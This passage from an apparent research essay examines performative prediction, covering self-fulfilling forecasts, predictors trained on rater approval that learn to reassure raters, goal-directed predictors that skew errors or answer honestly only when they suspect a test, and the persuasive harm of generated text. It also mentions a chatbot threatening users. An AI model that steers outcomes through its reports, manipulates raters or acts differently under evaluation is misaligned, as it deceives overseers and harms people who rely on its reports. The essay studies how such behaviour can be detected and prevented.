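3. The model learns only from historical data, which its predictions cannot affect, and then generalises badly to a setting where they can.
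4. Developers build powerful models by some method that does not use gradients at all.

Selection among whole models is worrying because it can undo the protection that ordinary training gives. Even if each forecaster learned only from the left-hand term, developers who keep the one with the lowest loss at the end of the year will favor one that happened to announce 0.99 and cause a run over one that announced 0.1. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* makes the same point about choosing training settings by the total loss of the models they produce.

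When a predictor is trained on historical data, its training score can't show whether it learned to report its honest estimate or to report whatever will score best, because both policies give identical answers on every past question. Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to expect honest reporting because it is simpler. Both policies have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser then has to do further calculation that didn't improve its score in training. The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to know how strongly training favours simpler policies in a large network.

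Reinforcement learning from human feedback can more directly lead a predictor to choose outputs for their effects. If developers train the bank predictor this way, a rater with savings in the bank may give 0.1 a better mark than 0.99, whichever is correct. Developers often do this training with policy-gradient methods, which try out different outputs and make the well-rewarded ones more likely. Treutlein and Hudson explain that these methods respond to the whole expected score, including any part that comes from the output's influence on the world. That includes its influence on the rater, so the training rewards outputs that reassure the rater. They also mention decoupled approval, in which the action the system takes and the action people evaluate are chosen independently, so an action can't gain approval by influencing the person who judges it. This argument is based on how the methods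 work, and an experiment would still have to show how strongly the effect applies to forecasters.

### Experiments and simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues measured how far the best-scoring announcement is from the true probabilities in randomly generated simulated worlds with five possible outcomes. They used a quadratic scoring rule and made the true probabilities depend linearly on the announced ones. In the 948 runs that finished in time, the announced distribution was on average 0.10 away from the true one and 0.15 away from the self-consistent one. Even if moving the forecast by one point moves the true probability by only a quarter of a point, the best announcement for a yes-or-no event under the logarithmic score can be off by up to five points. These figures describe what a perfect optimiser would do, and the simulations involved no learning.

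Hudson trained models in a toy world with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight context variables. A randomly initialised network determined the true probabilities. The model predicted the outcome of each action, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose, usually taking actions with higher expected value. Hudson let the training gradient flow through the decision, so the model could lower its loss by changing which action the decision-maker took.

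The model learned to do so. It became the most accurate of the trained models on the actions the decision-maker took, while its accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the point where the two measures diverged. Hudson explains that the distortion reinforces itself. If the model predicts an action badly, it does better when the decision-maker doesn't take that action, and it then has less incentive to learn to predict it.

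The experiment shows that a small network will exploit its influence if training rewards it for doing so. Hudson deliberately rewarded this behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce it. There seem to be few tests on language models. In 2019 Byrnes posed, as a homework problem for his readers, the question of whether current models choose answers this way. The newer work by Boeken and colleagues is mathematical, as is the newer work on calibrated performative predictions. Whether a language model trained to forecast would favour 0.99 over 0.1 is still mostly a matter of argument.

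### Hidden predictions and competing predictors

One remedy builds on Armstrong and O'Rourke's idea of rewarding an oracle only when nobody will read its answer. Developers pick a small share of questions at random, keep the answers secret until the events have happened, and train the model only on those questions. In the newspaper example, customers see no forecast on the hidden days, so the model learns to say 0.1. This method is slow and wastes the data from every published forecast. Hudson and Treutlein also expect operators to want the hidden answers. If operators reword a hidden question and publish the answer, that answer affects the outcome of the hidden question. A second oracle causes the problem described earlier. An answer that is accurate while hidden may also be wrong once people act on it. If the model told the intensive care unit that the risk of death was 90 per cent, staff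 would give the extra care and 20 per cent of the patients would die. The answer is still useful if staff know that it describes patients who don't get the extra care.

Another approach is to change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for yes-or-no questions, some rules bring the prediction with the best expected score arbitrarily close to the truth. These rules must penalize errors at some probabilities exponentially more than errors at others, so a model trained on them might predict badly near one half. No proper scoring rule achieves this with three or more outcomes, and even with two, the predictor still prefers some self-consistent predictions to others. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a theoretical model that includes audits.

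A predictor can also forecast the outcome of each possible response. "The risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it" stays true whatever the hospital does, because the forecast affects the patient only through the choice of treatment. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that a correct forecast of this kind exists if the forecast influences the outcome only through the response, but that the classical scoring rules can still give a false forecast a better score. If the predictor honestly reports 90 and 20 per cent, the hospital gives the extra care and the expected log loss is 0.50. If it reports 90 and 95 per cent, the hospital withholds the care and the expected loss is lower, at 0.33.

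Hudson's remedy is to make two predictors compete by scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. An easy-to-predict outcome helps both equally, so the subtraction cancels the benefit. Suppose one predictor claims a 95 per cent risk with extra care while the other honestly says 20 per cent. The hospital acts on the more hopeful prediction for each treatment, so it gives the extra care. The dishonest predictor has an expected loss of 2.41 against its rival's 0.50, so lying lowers its expected score by 1.91. Hudson proves that honest reporting by both predictors is an equilibrium and that the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can work. In the toy world, models Hudson trained this way became more accurate overall, and the method also removed manipulation a model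 had already learned.

The main proofs assume both predictors know the true probabilities. The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks about restaurants but not dishes, so a predictor can still push the diner toward a cheap meal by predicting disappointment. Predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions nobody takes, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random.

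Competition removes the reward for steering only if the predictors are pursuing the score. Two payment-seeking machines could both tell the investigators that there is a 5 per cent chance of another letter. Their scores would cancel to zero, as they would if both were honest, and the investigators would stop watching the account.

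## Tests that tell the two kinds of predictor apart

Reading a predictor's output won't settle which of the two kinds it is if all the output comes from the same situation, no matter how much there is.

If the payment-seeking machine is itself a noisy planner with the same estimates and the same β as the con artist, it prints each letter with the same probability as an accurate predictor of the con artist, which is 0.67 for letter A. After a thousand runs of each machine, the investigators have about 670 copies of A from both, and a million runs would only confirm that the proportions match.

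A test has to change something, because how well the output serves a goal doesn't tell the two kinds of predictor apart. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. No other rock would stop the water better, but if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size. A plumber who wanted to stop the water would fetch a bigger one. The plumber and the rock differ only in what happens when the pipe changes.

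### Four interventions

The first intervention changes what a report causes and keeps the evidence fixed. The con artist has already posted his next letter, and the investigators ask the machine for the probability that the envelope contains letter A. Before it answers, they toss a coin and tell it the result. They will file the report if the coin lands heads and send it to the bank if it lands tails, and the bank will close the con artist's account if the reported probability is above 0.5. An outcome-insensitive predictor reports 0.67 either way. The payment-seeking machine may report 0.67 on heads, when it has nothing to gain from lying, but on tails it reports something below 0.5.

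The test picks the reader by coin flip because a deliberate choice would itself be evidence. Investigators tend to call the bank when a case looks serious, so an honest predictor that knew the bank was reading might rightly raise its figure. The test uses a sealed envelope because no report can change its contents. If the report can influence the event, as in the bank run, or if the target anticipates the prediction, an honest answer may also change with the audience.

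A machine that seeks only accuracy passes this test, since it can't raise its score by misreporting the contents of an envelope. To detect it, we need a question whose answer it can influence. In the newspaper example, the accuracy-seeking machine announced 0.99 rather than 0.1. Suppose the bank raises more capital, so that it fails with probability 0.001 if customers stay. The self-consistent forecasts are now 0.001, with an expected loss of 0.008, and 0.99, with an expected loss of 0.06. The accuracy-seeking machine switches to 0.001. A predictor that starts from 0.6 and repeatedly corrects itself against the latest outcomes still ends at 0.99.

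The second intervention changes what the con artist believes. When the con artist believed the false rumour that the teacher's bank blocks hurried transfers, the accurate predictor's probability for letter A fell from 0.67 to 0.14. The payment-seeking machine still favours A, because it writes its own letters and knows that the rumour is false. If the bank really does block the transfers and the con artist hasn't heard, the predictor keeps A at 0.67 and the payment-seeking machine switches to B. The test works only where the payment-seeking machine knows something that the con artist doesn't. If it and the con artist have the same beliefs, both kinds of machine print the same letters.

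In the third test, the investigators replace the con artist's three letters with three from a genuine solicitor. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of genuine inheritance letters asked for a fee by bank transfer, so about 2 per cent of the predictor's letters should do so. A machine that has the goal of getting the teacher's money may imitate the solicitor's style well, but it will ask for the fee more often. It might also print honest letters for a while and wait for a better chance, so failing this test is stronger evidence than passing it.

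The fourth intervention is a check of the machine's record to see whether its errors favour one goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that intention is hard to establish but has a statistical signature, in that a system reliably brings about an outcome that behaviour not aimed at it would almost never produce. Suppose a machine has made 20 wrong estimates of fraud risk and every one was too low. If errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, the chance of this would be about one in a million.

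Errors can also share a cause unrelated to any goal. If banks rarely report fraud, a machine trained on their records will underestimate it everywhere. Investigators should therefore compare questions where a low estimate would help the suspected goal with questions where it would hurt. Bad records lower the estimates for both kinds of question. The payment-seeking machine understates the risk from its own scheme, but it may well overstate the risk from a rival targeting the same teacher.

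| What the investigators change | Outcome-insensitive predictor | Payment-seeking machine |
|---|---|---|
| The bank, not the file, gets the report | Still reports 0.67 for A | Drops its figure below 0.5 |
| The con artist believes a false rumour | Probability of A falls to 0.14 | Still favours A |
| A genuine solicitor replaces the con artist | About 2 per cent of letters ask for a fee | More letters ask for a fee |
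| The questions vary in whom an error would help | Errors do not follow the money | Errors favour payment |

These tests have limits with a very capable system. In the discussion under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the LessWrong post announcing the Scientist AI proposal, a commenter argued that several models of the world might fit the data equally well and give different, entirely consistent answers. A superintelligent system could choose whichever model served its goals, and nobody would find an error. The first intervention could still expose this if the choice changed with the stated use of the report, but only if the system believed the stated use. A goal-directed predictor that thinks the coin toss is a test has good reason to report 0.67, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can already detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their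 behaviour.

### A causal definition of an agent

The first intervention applies an idea that Kenton and colleagues turned into a formal definition. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions given what it observes) if its actions affected the world differently.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of three icy squares. The mouse chooses left or right and reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75. Otherwise it slips to the opposite square. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It would also go left if the cheese were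 still on the right with probability 0.9 but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a *mechanism*, a second variable that sets how the first depends on its causes. The mouse's decision rule is the mechanism of its choice, and the slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism of its position. An experimenter changes one mechanism, lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials, and sees whether its decision rule changes too. The mouse must have a chance to learn, because even a determined mouse will go the wrong way if someone moves the cheese once without warning.

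The same method can separate ends from means. If the experimenter stops the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets cheese, the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means. The mouse's response to the rule for handing out cheese doesn't depend on any later effect of the cheese, and it disappears only when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. This kind of link is called terminal. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that marks a variable as a decision if its mechanism responds to another variable's mechanism through a terminal link, and marks that other variable as a utility. They prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and utilities under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that the experimenter can make the necessary changes.

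A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so on this definition it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a finished reinforcement learning policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer learns, but the training process is.

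For a predictor, this suggests two versions of the first intervention. Investigators can describe the new use of the report in the input, which tests whether the finished network responds to it. Or developers can retrain the predictor in a setting where reports have different effects. A network trained only on a fixed set of past questions should turn out the same, apart from the randomness of training, while one trained on raters' approval will differ if the raters react differently. Retraining is expensive, but it can detect that training selected a system's outputs for their effects, even if the finished network does no further planning.

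The definition also counts as agents some systems that this distinction would not treat as goal-directed. In one common design for reinforcement learning, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts the reward each action will bring. The critic is scored only on accuracy, measured as the negative of the squared difference between the predicted and actual reward. Kenton and colleagues still classify it as a decision-maker, with accuracy as its utility, because its best prediction changes when the world changes. By the same reasoning, a training process that adjusts a weather forecaster to a score would count, although the forecasts don't affect the weather. Whether a system is an agent is therefore too coarse a question for investigators. They need to ask whether its report adapts when the report's own effects change. Kenton and colleagues recommend a test of this kind for goal-directed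 influence, which they distinguish from incidental influence.

Their analysis of a recommender system shows how easily such influence can enter unnoticed. An earlier proposal aimed to stop recommenders from pushing users toward extreme views that make their clicks easier to predict. It rewarded the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for real clicks. But developers commonly build such a model from records of how past users behaved. If people had reacted differently to the recommended content, the records would differ, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce different recommendations. The system therefore adapts to its influence on people, even though its reward includes no real clicks. Similarly, removing the direct feedback to a predictor may not be enough if another model in the training loop carries the same information.

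### A score for goal-directedness

The causal definition gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure instead. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The measure is how much better we can predict the system's behaviour by assuming it optimises a proposed utility function U than by guessing at random.

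The hypothesis has to make allowance for incompetent agents as well as perfect ones. For a single decision, the measure therefore uses the noisy-planner formula with whichever β fits best:

score = max over β of E[ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)].

Here n is the number of available actions, P_β is the noisy planner's probability, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For a series of decisions, the score is the sum of the terms.

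In one example, a mouse sees the cheese and moves toward it 80 per cent of the time, with a utility of +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives the move toward the cheese a probability of exactly 80 per cent. The average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that moves at random scores zero.

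MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, the score fell toward zero. When they enlarged the goal region, the score of an optimal agent also fell, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at anything. A score computed by searching over many possible utility functions stayed higher, because the agent still headed for the nearest part of the region and so behaved as if that part alone were its goal.

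A faithful predictor gets the same score as the agent it predicts if someone posts its samples, because the measure depends only on the probabilities of the actions and on what those actions cause. Suppose the con artist's estimates of $300, $200 and $100 are correct. With probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the average log probability of his letters is −0.83, against −1.10 for random choice among three letters, so he scores 0.27 for seeking money. A predictor with the same probabilities, whose letters reach the same teacher, also scores 0.27. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system has no goal-directedness toward something it can't affect, so if the investigators put the predictor's letters in a drawer, it scores zero, even though nothing inside it has changed.

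This result seems reasonable for a measure of behaviour, since the teacher deals with the same stream of letters in either case. But it means we can't tell from a high score whose goal the letters serve.

The measure separates the two kinds of predictor better when investigators apply it to numerical reports and vary the truth. Suppose they look at many con artists, each of whom loses his account if the report on him is above 0.5, and the honest figure is above 0.5 for half of them. The decision is whether to report high or low, and U is +1 if the account survives and −1 if it doesn't. An honest predictor reports low half the time, which is no better for the accounts than tossing a coin, so it scores zero. A machine that protects con artists always reports low and scores 0.69. With only one con artist, whose honest figure is 0.67, the two would score the same. The honest predictor would always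 report high, which is the worst choice for his account, and the measure gives a system that reliably does worst the same score as one that reliably does best. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score of a system that reliably does worst could be made negative instead.

The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. If U can be any function of a system's own actions, every deterministic system gets the maximum score, because its goal can always be described as doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A system may also get a low score because the chosen variables leave out what it is trying to affect.

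They also criticise the causal definition, because it gives different answers about the same mouse depending on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. They concede that their own measure covers only the situations in which the system operates, and that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them to different places. They suggest that studying behaviour under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might help to distinguish true goals from spurious ones. The investigators would therefore need to compute the score before and after each intervention, since a single score is little evidence of why the machine behaves as it does.

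### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues wanted a property they could state exactly and prove of their ideal predictor. They call it *consequence-invariance*. The idea is that if two futures are equally probable beforehand and the past doesn't favour either, a predictor with no stake in the outcome should treat them alike.

Suppose a bank manager will toss a fair coin tomorrow to decide which of two accounts to audit. One test swaps the names "heads" and "tails", along with everything that follows from each. The swap changes neither the past nor the prior probabilities, so an outcome-insensitive predictor should give heads and tails the same probability. Its predictions about what follows heads should also become its predictions about what follows tails, with the accounts exchanged. A predictor that skews its answers to protect the first account breaks this symmetry.

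In symbols, let Ω be the set of possible worlds and P₀ the prior over them. Let σ be a relabelling that matches each world with exactly one other world (or with itself), leaves the past unchanged, and preserves the prior, so that P₀(σE) = P₀(E) for every event E. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every such σ and every question that Q can answer in both forms. The deployed predictions count as part of the future. The definition therefore covers attempts to influence events by announcing one figure rather than another. Where the past already settles a future event, no σ moves that event, and the property doesn't constrain what Q says about it.

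The proof for the exact posterior is short. Let D be the training data. Because D lies in the past, σD = D, and so

P₀(σy | σx, D) = P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D) = P₀(y and x and D) / P₀(x and D) = P₀(y | x, D).

The middle step uses only the fact that σ preserves the prior.

Bengio and colleagues use a random walk to illustrate what the property excludes. A marker on the integers moves one step left or right at each turn. Its probability of moving right is whatever the predictor announces, except that announcements below ¼ are treated as ¼ and those above ¾ as ¾. Any announcement between those limits is correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor should make. A goal-directed predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker toward whatever position served its goal.

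Now exchange left and right throughout. This mirror swap preserves the prior, provided that the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

Q(right | z) = Q(left | −z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

Let the predictor's bias toward the right be b(z) = Q(right | z) − ½. The condition becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so the bias is an odd function of position and b(0) = 0. If the predictor assigns probability 0.7 to right at position −3, it must assign 0.3 to right at position 3.

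A predictor whose goal is to bring the marker to 5 has to push right from every position below 5, so it might announce 0.7 at both −3 and 3. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this because its bias is odd. If it announces 0.7 at −3, it must announce 0.3 at 3, and it has no bias at 0, so it cannot push right from there either.

One limitation that Bengio and colleagues state is that the property doesn't protect a target that the symmetry leaves in place. Position 0 is its own mirror image, and a predictor that announces 0.7 at −3 and 0.3 at 3 has an odd bias that keeps pulling the marker back to 0. An odd bias can also drive the marker away from 0 on whichever side it is. In a variant of the example, they put the positions on a circle and add a random shift after deployment. The relabellings can then change the shift, and an invariant predictor can't favour any particular position.

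The second limitation is that the protection depends on having enough symmetries. Each event that someone might steer toward needs relabellings that map it to separate, equally likely alternatives that the predictor's questions can express. The walk's mirror image provides such an alternative, but it's hard to say what would do so for a bank fraud. Bengio and colleagues call this requirement a critical caveat and do not analyse it.

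They present consequence-invariance as a specification "rather than a practical black-box test", because showing a violation requires producing a symmetry that moves the relevant events. Nor is the property a reliable sign of whether a predictor has goals. A predictor that answers ½ to everything satisfies it but is useless. A predictor whose errors happen to be lopsided for reasons unrelated to goals violates it, as an untrained network almost certainly will. They therefore require invariance of the training process and its objective rather than of every predictor produced during training. This requirement supports their bound on how often training yields a dangerous predictor, although they say the requirement is also difficult to certify from behaviour.

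Investigators could still build small symmetries, like the coin toss that chooses which account to audit, and check whether the predictor's answers mirror each other. A failure would be worth investigating, but passing would cover only the symmetries they had built.

The proof also supports the inference that consequence-invariance can't by itself exclude steering content. The exact posterior is consequence-invariant, yet it predicts steering agents as faithfully as the data allow. If the data show that the con artist will probably send letter A, the posterior gives letter A a high probability. His wish for the teacher's money is part of the past, which relabelling doesn't change, so predicting how that wish affects his writing breaks no symmetry. Bengio and colleagues also argue that one can in principle recover ordinary next-word predictions from such a posterior by querying it about all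 the continuations that begin with a given word. Someone who did this repeatedly and sampled a word each time would end up with the con artist's letter. Consequence-invariance constrains the predictor's own influence on which future comes about, but the influence in the letter is the con artist's.

### When a classification becomes a move

A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, under *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, challenged the whole distinction. The Scientist AI paper had contrasted its classifier without goals with a chess-playing AI, which has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. The commenter answered that one could easily train a system that merely classifies chess moves by quality, and that only labeling its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications" would make it an agent. One can describe even a language model as merely predicting the next token,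 so the commenter thought that being able to describe a system as non-agentic tells us very little.

The objection is strong. Suppose the classifier gives a knight move a 0.7 chance of winning, a queen move 0.5 and a pawn move 0.3. Always playing the top-rated move turns the classifier into a chess player, whatever its outputs are called, and it will be a strong player if the ratings are good.

The best reply came from another participant, who was defending a version of the case rather than the paper's own. What makes powerful agents worrying, on this account, is that they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes even if people try to prevent those outcomes. Their outputs therefore have to depend on how people will respond. An oracle chooses its answers by a criterion such as truth, which doesn't depend on the response. (The participant set self-fulfilling prophecies aside.)

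The first intervention turns this reply into a test by telling the system that its operator will play the *lowest*-rated move from now on. A classifier still gives the knight move 0.7, because the move is as good as before, so the operator plays the pawn and probably loses. A system that has the goal of winning gives the knight move the lowest rating. The test separates the two systems by changing what their output causes, and relabeling that output from "classification" to "move" has no effect. A frozen chess network that had learned to pick winning moves without further planning might not adapt either, in which case developers would have to retrain it under the new rule to see what its training had selected for.

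So the objection defeats any definition of agency based on the form of a system's output, but not one based on what the output responds to. The classifier and the person who plays its top-rated move still form a goal-directed system together, much as the actor and the critic do. Kenton and colleagues warn that a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent would wrongly suggest that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. The LessWrong commenter thought people could easily build such a combination by accident, whenever some consistent process leads from an oracle's outputs to the world. Another participant gave the example of asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then putting it in.

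## Why indifference to outcomes does not make outputs harmless

A predictor could pass every test in the previous section and still print a letter that costs the teacher her money.

The argument that harm carries over from a target agent to its predictor has three premises:

1. The harm a text does depends on the text, on who reads it and on the circumstances in which they read it.
2. An accurate predictor prints each text about as often as the target would write it.
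3. The predictor's texts reach the same readers as the target's would, in the same circumstances.

If all three premises hold, the predictor's texts do about as much harm on average as the target's. None of the premises depends on what the predictor prefers, so the conclusion also applies to an outcome-insensitive predictor. The conclusion is about the samples a predictor prints, not the probabilities it reports.

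### How close the harm has to be

Suppose letters A, B and C defraud a reader with probability 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05. (The con artist put A's chance of success at 0.60, so he was too optimistic.) He sends them with probability 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, as the noisy-planner formula gave earlier. On average, then, one of his letters defrauds its reader with probability

0.67 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.05 ≈ 0.25.

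Now let P(x) be the probability that the target writes text x, Q(x) the probability that the predictor prints it, and h(x) the harm it does. The two expected harms differ by the sum of [P(x) − Q(x)] × h(x) over all texts. To limit this sum we need a measure of how far apart P and Q are. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of texts. It is 0 if P and Q are the same, and 1 if the predictor never prints anything the target would write.

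Since P and Q each add up to one, the texts that the target favours have an excess probability of exactly TV, and so do the texts that the predictor favours. In the worst case, all of one excess falls on the most harmful text and all of the other on the least harmful. So the expected harms differ by at most

TV × (highest harm − lowest harm).

Developers can't easily measure the total variation distance for long texts, but training does measure log loss. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is

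KL = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

which equals the predictor's expected log loss minus the loss of a perfect predictor that reports P itself. It is therefore the predictor's excess log loss. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, connects the two quantities:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

The most and least harmful of the three letters differ in harm by 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A predictor with an excess log loss of 0.02 has a total variation distance of at most 0.1 from the con artist, so its average harm is within 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 of the con artist's. With an excess log loss of 0.0002, the difference is at most 0.0025. The con artist's letters defraud about 253 of every thousand readers. The less accurate predictor's letters defraud between 228 and 278, and the more accurate predictor's letters defraud between about 250 and 256.

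For example, a predictor that gives the letters probabilities of 0.57, 0.30 and 0.13 has an excess log loss of about 0.02, and its letters defraud about 238 readers in a thousand. A machine that printed the three letters at random would have an excess of 0.27 and defraud only 183. Training that machine to predict the con artist well raises the number to about 253. If the target were an honest solicitor, the same inequality would keep the harm low.

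For long texts, the inequality is weaker than it looks, because the excess losses on each word add up. An excess of 0.001 per word over a 300-word letter comes to 0.3, which allows a gap of nearly 0.10 in the example. In practice the gap may be much smaller, since many differences in wording don't affect whether anyone pays. If the harm depends only on a few features, such as the deadline and the size of the fee, the gap will be small as long as the predictor gets those features about right.

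Rare harms are a more serious problem. Suppose one in 10,000 of the target's letters causes a disaster. For a predictor within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the target, as many as 101 in 10,000 could, about a hundred times as many. So a low average loss doesn't rule out a goal-directed predictor that distorts its output on a few occasions when it matters most.

### Reports, readers and blame

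The objection that a prediction is only a report is correct while the letter stays in the investigators' file, because the third premise is then false. The argument applies once someone posts the letter.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) agree in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that goals belong to the characters and not to the simulator. But they write that when role-play can affect the world, through a user or through tools such as email, the distinction between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. On their account, a model with the right prompt plays a rejected lover because stories are full of rejected lovers. The character can still emotionally manipulate a vulnerable user who believes it has real feelings.

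Another objection is that the con artist wrote for a retired teacher with distant relatives, while the predicted letter may reach a plumber who has none. The plumber will probably throw it away, but he would have thrown away the con artist's own letter too. The argument is about how the two letters affect the same reader.

A better version of this objection is that a predictor can match the target's overall proportions without matching what it writes to each reader. Suppose half of a con artist's readers use one bank and half use another, and he always names the right one. A predictor trained on his letters, without the readers' details, names each bank half the time. It matches the overall proportions exactly, but it names the wrong bank in half its letters, and those readers become suspicious. The inequality holds only if the predictor matches the target for each reader, given everything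 the target knew about that reader.

An output can do harm even when the user is at fault. If someone posts the predicted letter to the teacher, that person committed the fraud and should repay her, but her loss is the same whoever is to blame. The user may also be innocent. Shanahan and colleagues note that users can draw a chatbot into an unintended role without realising it, and an office clerk who asks a machine to continue a correspondence may post the result in good faith. If the user does intend fraud, indifference won't stop the predictor from helping, because it has no stake in who gets the money and will print the letter for anyone.

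### What generated text does to readers

Experiments are needed to measure how much harm the texts do. The closest measured case to the predictor in the example uses an old model, GPT-3 davinci, whose base version had only its initial training in prediction, as Hubinger and colleagues note. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) started from six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave the model one or two sentences containing the article's main point, along with three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects, and had it write three new articles.

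In a December 2021 survey of 8,221 American adults, 24.4 per cent of people who had read nothing on a topic agreed with the main claim, for instance that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the US–Mexico border. Agreement was 47.4 per cent among those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent among those who read the model's version. The model's articles therefore raised agreement by about five sixths as much as the originals did, which is roughly what we would expect, given the argument, from a fairly good predictor of propagandists.

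Two of the 18 generated articles failed to make the intended claim. Without them, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, and the difference from the originals was no longer statistically significant. When the researchers wrote the prompts in better English and also kept only the best of the three articles on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 per cent, higher than for the originals. We can explain all of these figures without supposing that GPT-3 had a goal. People made the articles more persuasive by choosing outputs for their effect. The survey measured agreement right after respondents read a single article, so it is weak evidence about lasting harm.

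Current chat models can be more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, the models moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In an experiment with real money, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than those who talked to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

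Much of the models' advantage seems to come from writing more, and faster. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. A faithful predictor of a debater would also write short replies. But its owner could run thousands of copies, and the total harm would grow with the number of readers even if the harm per conversation stayed the same.

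Readers were a weak safeguard, since participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive. A label such as "this is what a fraudster would write" might work better, because the reader would learn what is wrong with the message.

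The effects faded with time. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on a new decision to give. This is reassuring about opinions, but it would not help the teacher, because she loses her money the first time she believes a letter.

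*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways manipulation can do harm. *Process harm* comes from trying to get round someone's reasoning, whether or not it works. *Outcome harm* occurs if it does work and leads the person to a belief or action that is bad for them. The researchers tested Google's chat model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health.

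In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the instructions told the model to use such cues. The share was 8.8 per cent when the instructions gave the model only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Despite this difference, the two groups of participants often changed their beliefs and behaviour to a similar extent. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other people was associated with more. The cue counts came from another language model, and the outcomes were only stand-ins for harm because the investment funds and food supplements in the study were fictitious.

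Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as a deliberate attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, so a predictor without goals may not manipulate anyone by that definition. But they count cues in the text, and a predictor reproduces its target's cues. Let h(x) be 1 if a reply contains a cue and 0 if it doesn't. If the target uses cues in 30 per cent of its replies, a predictor with an excess log loss of 0.02 per reply uses them in 20 to 40 per cent, regardless of who reads them. Outcome harm also depends on the reader, and a text without cues can still cause it. For example, Letter B is only a friendly note, but it leads to one reader in five being defrauded.

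None of these chat models is a pure predictor. Their developers trained them further after the initial training on prediction, and the researchers instructed them to persuade. The results are evidence about h(x), the effect of a text on a reader, but they don't explain why a system without goals would output such a text.

### Outputs that someone carries out

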